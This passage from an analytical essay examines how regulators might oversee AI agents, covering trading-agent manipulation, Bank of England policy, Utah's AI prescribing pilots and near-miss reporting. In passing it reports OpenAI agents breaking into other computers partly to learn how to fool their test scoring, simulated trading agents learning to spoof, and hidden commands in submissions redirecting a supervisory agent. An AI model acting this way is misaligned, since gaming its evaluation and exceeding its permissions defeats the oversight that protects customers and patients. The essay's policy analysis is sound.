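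Wellman has used trading agents to think about autonomous agents in general since well before ChatGPT. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Wellman (2016) imagined a program that looks for arbitrage, meaning a price gap between markets that it can profit from. He described four increasingly aggressive levels of behaviour. At the first, the program simply searches for price gaps. At the second, it tries to widen them by moving the market, for example by spoofing. At the third, it tries to create new ones by inventing financial instruments or deliberately splitting up a market. At the fourth, it maliciously subverts the market itself.

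The levels fit the cases surprisingly well, although not in order. The arbitrageurs of 2010 were at the searching level, and the simulated programs that learned to spoof or to move a benchmark were at the level of moving the market. No trading case reached the top level. The closest match came from outside finance, when OpenAI's agents stopped working on their task and attacked other computers, partly to learn how to fool the system that scored them.

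Regulators' tools for trading algorithms cover searching the market and moving it, because a program does both through orders. They do not cover a program that steals a password or breaks into an exchange's computers. A narrow algorithm cannot do either, so securities regulators never had to plan for it. Trading is least useful as a test case for this kind of behavior, and regulators' experience might make them most overconfident here.

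Wellman's work on detection should also be applied to general agents with care. He told the Senate that regulators and manipulators are in a kind of arms race, since a manipulator can learn from every improvement in surveillance. In his group's studies, however, a program that disguised its manipulation also manipulated less effectively. This is encouraging, but it probably depends on the fact that spoofing works only if other traders see the false orders. An agent that copies a private file does not need anyone to notice, so it may be able to hide what it does without becoming less effective.

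One of his older ideas carries over better. In 2016 he proposed public programs that would search for arbitrage without trading, as an early warning of what other people's AI might be finding. A regulator could similarly run a general-purpose agent in a sealed copy of a payment system and record the weaknesses it found. The regulator would learn about these weaknesses before customers lost money, but given the OpenAI case, it should check that the copy is properly sealed.

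### What false confidence would look like

A regulatory tool can stop working before a crisis reveals the failure. Until then, the regulator can usually still point out that the rule exists, that firms are happy with it and that nothing has gone wrong. The best evidence of false confidence would be a drill or an accident in which a tool failed because a condition it needed was missing, after the regulator had publicly relied on it. A weaker sign would be that a regulator could not identify the gate that an agent's actions pass through, or had never checked that all of them pass through it.

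The Bank of England is a useful test because it changed its tone within 90 days. On 1 April 2026, Breeden wrote to the Treasury Committee to reject its criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The Bank's letter described steps to make existing regulation "flexible, outcomes-focussed and effective", and said the industry had welcomed the approach. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the FCA also rejected the criticism, and that all three stressed that existing frameworks already applied. On 30 June, Breeden gave the speech about frameworks that were not built for agents. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a Reuters report, called this a potential shift after "years of insistence" that existing frameworks were enough.

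Some of this looks like false confidence. Firms' approval of a rule that binds them is poor evidence that it works, and the Bank had reason for doubt. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants told the Bank in February that the usual controls were under strain as AI agents moved into core processes. The April letter said that firms' risk management would have to change, but not that the Bank's own framework might be inadequate.

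But the Bank had been looking for reasons to change its mind. Hall's warning about trading agents came two years before the speech. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by Les Commons, reports that in October 2025 he told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet, but that part of its job was to ask "are we wrong?" The April letter kept the need for new guardrails under review and described work simulating how trading agents might herd. The letter and the speech therefore differ less than the Reuters account suggests.

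The change of view mostly reflects learning, which was unusual in that no crash in Britain forced it. Breeden gave the speech eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. She attributed her concern to the speed of progress in AI, including a jump in hacking ability that had surprised the Bank that spring. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites recent incidents as further evidence that agents are hard to control, individually and in groups. Hall had returned to the subject two weeks earlier, warning that trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

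So far, though, the Bank has mainly detected a problem and begun to explain it. It has not announced findings from its simulation project, and the FCA's framework for agents is still a plan. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee believes that agents still have only a limited role in the most important financial functions, and wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. If agents herd in the simulations and the rules don't change, the speech will be evidence that the Bank understood the risk, but not that it learned how to reduce it.

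## What would make staged deployment teach regulators

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps and widening its permissions or user base only after each one. Robinhood did something like this with its trading agents, and said it wanted to learn from the early adopters. Regulators could have learned from them too, but nobody appears to have designed the stages with regulators in mind.

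OpenAI made a well-known case for gradual release, often called iterative deployment, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). No developer can foresee everything people will do with a new system, so it is safer to release a weaker version, watch how people use and misuse it, and fix what went wrong before releasing a stronger one. Meanwhile, lawmakers and the public can try the technology and adapt their institutions to it. If a developer kept its systems private until they were very powerful, everyone else would have to adapt all at once.

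Regulators took a long time to respond to each crash, so they need the time that staged deployment provides. But time and exposure don't guarantee that they learn anything. Navinder Sarao spoofed the futures market on more than 400 trading days before American authorities charged him. Developers also learn from each stage before regulators do, because they have the logs. They usually decide when the next stage begins, and a competitor's launch may affect that decision more than whether any regulator has understood the last stage.

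### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried to give the regulator a part in each stage. Its Office of AI Policy, created in 2024, can relax a state rule for one product for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. These arrangements are called regulatory sandboxes. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, their main purpose is to gather evidence on whether a rule should change.

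On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. Patients pay $4.99 and submit basic health information and photographs of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or has severe acne. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. Robinhood's disclaimers, by contrast, leave customers with all the risk of the orders their agents place.

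*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy, review prescriptions after the AI has issued them up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. But Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the second stage would cover about 500 further patients, and the state's FAQ describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly audits of at least 10 percent of cases in the third. Some of these differences may be loose wording, but it should be easy to find out how often anyone checks the third stage, because most patients will eventually be in it.

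An older pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained that it had learned of the agreement late. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal, and invited the board to examine the data. The board and the Office of AI Policy have since set up a joint working group, which gives the office regular criticism from people who understand medicine and don't work for the company.

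*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that the renewal pilot was still in its first phase in November, with a practitioner authorising every request. This is slower than Robinhood's rollout and mildly encouraging, because it suggests that moving between stages depends on more than elapsed time.

The state has already begun to draft a law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the proposal of 24 November, which would let AI prescribe without "meaningful review" only inside the sandbox. For a review to count as meaningful, a clinician would have to do it before the patient receives the prescription, with enough time and information to reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. By that standard, only the first stage of the acne pilot includes meaningful review. The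 draft is necessarily cautious, because the state had only seven weeks of experience with the acne pilot and none with the renewal pilot's later phases.

### What 500 good prescriptions can prove

Suppose physicians check the first 100 acne prescriptions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero, since a system that makes a mistake in 3 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 cases without one. Statisticians use this to set an upper bound. If *n* cases contain no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate *p* is the value that satisfies:

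(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Cases checked, with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent, or about 1 in 34 |
| 250 | 1.2 percent, or about 1 in 84 |
| 500 | 0.6 percent, or about 1 in 167 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000 |

One error in the 500 cases would raise the bound from 0.6 to about 0.95 percent. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, the error rate stays the same and the physicians notice every mistake.

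Whether 0.6 percent is good enough depends on the harm. It may well be for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill someone, because a million prescriptions could include 6,000 serious errors. Utah's policy requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Nolla also tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none had contained an error, the bound would be about 0.03 percent, but the company's adviser did not give KSL the number of errors, and patients using the product may behave differently from test cases.

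Serious errors are harder to detect once physicians check only a sample. If the system treats 10,000 patients a month and makes a serious error for one in 1,000, it makes ten serious errors a month. Physicians reviewing a 10 percent sample would find one of them on average, and in about a third of months they would find none. Utah partly makes up for this by requiring a full review of any reported adverse event, but patients can only report harm they notice.

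### What the count leaves out

A count of good prescriptions applies only to the version of the system that wrote them. If Nolla changed its model after the 300th patient, the first 500 cases would include only 200 from the new version, and the upper bound for that version would be 1.5 percent instead of 0.6. Doctronic may face this problem. Its physicians judged about a third of the AI's refusals to renew a prescription overly cautious, and one of its founders said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but the refusals it removes are the borderline cases, and regulators can learn little from the earlier evidence about how safely the new version handles them.

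Some harms also take longer to appear than a stage lasts. A physician who reviews a prescription the week it is written can see that the dose is right, but not that the rash was misdiagnosed and will get worse over the winter.

Other effects appear only when many people use a system. In a trial with 100 customers, if the water company's false page misled every agent, they would together buy $400,000 of its shares, which might pass unnoticed. With 10,000 customers, the same mistake could move the price a lot and affect other investors. Acne treatment also has this kind of effect. The drugs Nolla may prescribe include clindamycin, an antibiotic. Heavy use of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria to spread, so the total prescribed could be too high even if each prescription was reasonable.

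To solve this problem, regulators would have to simulate the next stage before allowing it, using as many agents as the stage would have. Once the stage began, they would have to watch totals as well as individual cases, because checking more individual cases would not be enough.

### A pilot with a control group

The SEC's Tick Size Pilot was much better designed to answer a question. It tested whether trading in smaller companies' shares would improve if prices moved in steps of five cents instead of one. Supporters hoped that dealers would earn more on each trade and therefore offer to buy and sell more shares. From October 2016, about 1,200 companies' shares traded under one of three versions of the wider step, while more than 1,000 others kept the one-cent step as a control group.

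Dealers did offer more shares at the best prices, but many investors paid more to trade, especially those with small orders. The SEC let the pilot expire in 2018. Without a control group, the SEC would have struggled to separate the pilot's effects from other changes in the market. Share prices were unusually calm in 2017 and fell sharply in February 2018, but both groups went through the same events. If trading costs had risen by 3 cents a share in the test group and 2 cents in the control group, the wider step would have accounted for only 1 cent of the increase.

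Utah's acne pilot apparently has no such comparison. It measures how often physicians agree with the AI, which doesn't show who was wrong when they disagree. The state could instead assign willing patients at random to the AI or to a physician working online. Other physicians could then judge the prescriptions without knowing which came from the AI. But the study would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 2 percent from one of 1 percent. A start-up might reasonably refuse to wait for that many patients to enroll, and patients might not want to be assigned at random.

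Trading agents would be easier to study. A broker with 200,000 agentic accounts could require human approval of every trade in a random half of new accounts, then compare losses and complaints between the two halves after six months. Regulators would learn whether human approval helps, which they could not determine from the warnings at Citigroup because that was a single accident.

Sandboxes rarely work like this, because they start with a company's problem. The company wants to sell something that a rule blocks, and the regulator helps it find a lawful way to do so. The regulator learns something from this, but the companies that apply are probably more careful than average, and they choose which products to bring.

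Britain's FCA is partway between these approaches. In its AI Lab's live testing service, firms try AI systems with real customers while the regulator advises them. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest and Monzo. Live testing should show the FCA problems that a firm's paperwork would not, but the service is mainly for firms that want to launch a product.

Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, recommends that the lab also help the FCA develop its own ability to assess models, so that it doesn't have to rely only on what firms and AI companies tell it. The lab would publish what it learned and periodically check whether it was improving the FCA's understanding. Sandboxes would benefit from the same periodic check. Mills does not want the lab to certify products, which is sensible, because firms might treat a certificate as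 a substitute for their own tests.

### Choosing the pass mark first

A stage works as a test only if the regulator has decided in advance what would count as failing it. Utah lets pilots like Nolla's advance to the second stage only if the AI agrees with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and misses no "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as pregnant women.

Doctronic's results from its first five months vary with how agreement is defined. When the AI recommended a renewal, the first physician to review it agreed 91 percent of the time. If that physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two approved in 97 percent of cases. Doctronic would therefore meet a 95 percent pass mark only if the second physician's approvals counted. A second opinion is a reasonable way to settle a disputed case, but it biases the measurement of safety.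 Nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved, so the second review could only raise the score. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

A pass mark based on few cases is less precise than it looks. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 89 to 98 percent.

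The main objection to fixing the pass mark in advance is that regulators know least at the start. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy was good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said, according to Tanner. Utah has already had to correct one of its criteria. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each of its 191 drugs. It now needs 250 within each group of medications, and only that group advances. The state made this change without waiting for an accident, whereas exchanges usually rewrote their circuit breakers after one had failed. A regulator could remain free to tighten a pass mark at any time but commit to publishing a reason for loosening it.

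Developers can also tailor their systems to a known pass mark. OpenAI's agents broke into another company partly to learn how their test was scored. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing the standard and keeping the test cases secret.

### Near misses, logs and evaluators

Regulators will see too few accidents during a short pilot to learn much from them, so they need reports of near misses, such as a pregnant patient whom the system almost treated. Utah's companies must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours. They also submit regular figures on hard stops, disagreements with physicians, complaints and cases passed to a human. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have been a very useful near-miss report, but California's narrower definition of what must be reported might not have covered it.

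Firms object that a near-miss report gives plaintiffs evidence against them, and a company that fears a lawsuit may classify fewer incidents as near misses. Aviation has partly addressed this problem. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, who receive some protection from penalties in return. A similar arrangement for AI would need limits so that a company couldn't report a dangerous practice and then continue it. It would also produce many reports, and regulators could overlook the important ones, as Knight's staff overlooked the warning emails they received.

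Near-miss reports still depend on what the company notices. In Utah, outside auditors are supposed to check these reports by reviewing decision logs, with patients' identities removed, and testing the system's guardrails. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's early update on the renewal pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but an outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The state judged that these weaknesses posed little danger to typical users, and admitted that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

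For general-purpose agents, regulators would need access to the model as well as the logs, so they could rerun a decision or test a new version before customers get it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators with a legal right to be there would not have to worry about being invited back, a concern that METR admits affected some of its wording about OpenAI.

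This proposal faces two serious objections. First, evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to think like its staff or hope to work there. Rotating them regularly would help, but it would also reduce their expertise. Second, companies have good reasons to protect their models from theft. Futures traders raised a similar objection when the CFTC wanted their source code, and the agency eventually gave up. Evaluators could avoid most of this problem by running their own tests on the company's computers and taking away only the results. The SAFE AI Act's timing is harder to defend, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Robinhood's agents went from early adopters to every customer in less than a quarter of that time.

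### AI tools for the regulators

More reports and logs are useful only if somebody can read them. Mills proposes an "agentic supervisory model", in which the FCA would use AI agents to sort firms' submissions, compare them with the rules, draft requests for information and watch for patterns across the market. The agents could recommend actions or prepare them for approval, but people would make the decisions.

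His best argument concerns harm that is too small for any one firm to see. Suppose 50 firms use the same AI model and each normally gets 10 complaints a month about it. An update makes the model slightly worse, and complaints rise to 12 at each firm. For a single firm, an increase of two is well within the normal monthly variation. Across all 50 firms, complaints rise from 500 to 600, which would almost never happen by chance. Only someone with all the firms' figures could see this, and the FCA could see it early if firms reported in a common format.

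Firms would have to pay for that format, and Mills accepts that smaller firms may need simpler systems or more time. He also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking if the FCA reacted to every small change.

The plan has other weaknesses that come from the technology. An agent that reads firms' submissions could follow a hidden command in one of them, just as a customer's trading agent could follow one on a false web page. Human approval may also become a formality. A supervisor who approves 200 machine-written requests in an afternoon is in effect leaving the decisions to the agents. Utah's draft law does not accept a review by a clinician who has too many cases and too little time, and the FCA could apply the same test to its own staff.

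In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose a more elaborate system with four layers. Controls beside each AI model would act within milliseconds, and a second set would enforce the firm's policies. Regulators would run agents that receive anonymised data from many firms and look for collusion or instability. Independent auditors would check the other three layers. Kurshan and colleagues share Azzutti's view that one test before use is not enough for a system that keeps learning. In their case study, trading agents learn to spoof, and the layers isolate the harmful behaviour as it happens.

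The first layer has the most support from the history of trading, since an automatic limit beside Knight's router would have stopped it in seconds or minutes. The regulators' layer is more speculative. Anonymised data would need a consistent code for each trader, like the one in the Consolidated Audit Trail. The agents in different layers might share blind spots if they used the same underlying model. Kurshan and colleagues want a variety of designs partly to make the system more robust, but a regulator with a small budget may buy whichever model everyone else uses.

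### Drills and the staff to run them

Regulators can test much of this without waiting for a failure. Utah could submit an invented patient with a hidden reason not to receive a drug, or ask Nolla to switch secretly to a weaker model for a day under full physician review. It could then measure how long the company took to notice, how long the report took to reach the state, and whether anyone there knew what to do with it. In a similar drill, exchanges found faults in their trading-halt plans months before they needed the halts.

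A drill takes skilled people away from other work, and firms may prepare for the exercise instead of for an accident. Unannounced drills are more informative but riskier, because a mistake during one could affect real customers. Running the drill on a copy of the system avoids that risk if the copy is fully isolated.

The staff who run drills also have to stay long enough to carry lessons from one drill to the next. SEC chairman Paul Atkins told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had gone from about 5,000 employees to about 4,200 in less than a year. Those totals don't show how many of the people who left understood trading systems, and a smaller agency with better tools might still do the job. But the SEC has also cut the budget of its audit trail, so it has been losing data as well as staff. Mills expects the FCA to need substantial retraining and new technical skills. AI companies pay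 far more than regulators for some of these skills, so Congress or Parliament would have to accept higher salaries for a few specialists. Short secondments from industry are cheaper, but the specialists take what they learned with them when they leave.

### Going back a stage

Regulators also need to be able to reverse a stage. Under Utah's rules, a severe incident triggers an immediate return to full physician review, and the state can end a pilot at any time for any reason. Its power to make smaller changes is less clear, because the acne agreement requires every party, including the company, to sign any amendment to the safety plan.

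Smaller reversals are often better than ending a pilot. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of autonomy for clinical AI, assigned to each task in its setting instead of to the whole system. They would downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. Utah has done something similar by removing the drugs butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list while letting the rest of the pilot continue. A broker could likewise stop agents from trading shares in very small companies without disconnecting them entirely.

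Reversal gets harder as a product grows. Full review is easy for Nolla's first 100 patients. But if the company later writes 10,000 prescriptions a month and two physicians must each spend three minutes on every one, review would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time physicians. The company would need to have them available on the day something went wrong. If it had let them go because the later stages didn't require them, patients would have to wait for treatment, and the state would be under pressure to leave the AI running. Keeping enough reviewers on call would use up some of the savings that made the AI attractive, and companies would object to paying reviewers who had little to do. Regulators could require fewer reviewers as evidence accumulates, but they should set the number before each expansion, while the company still needs their permission.
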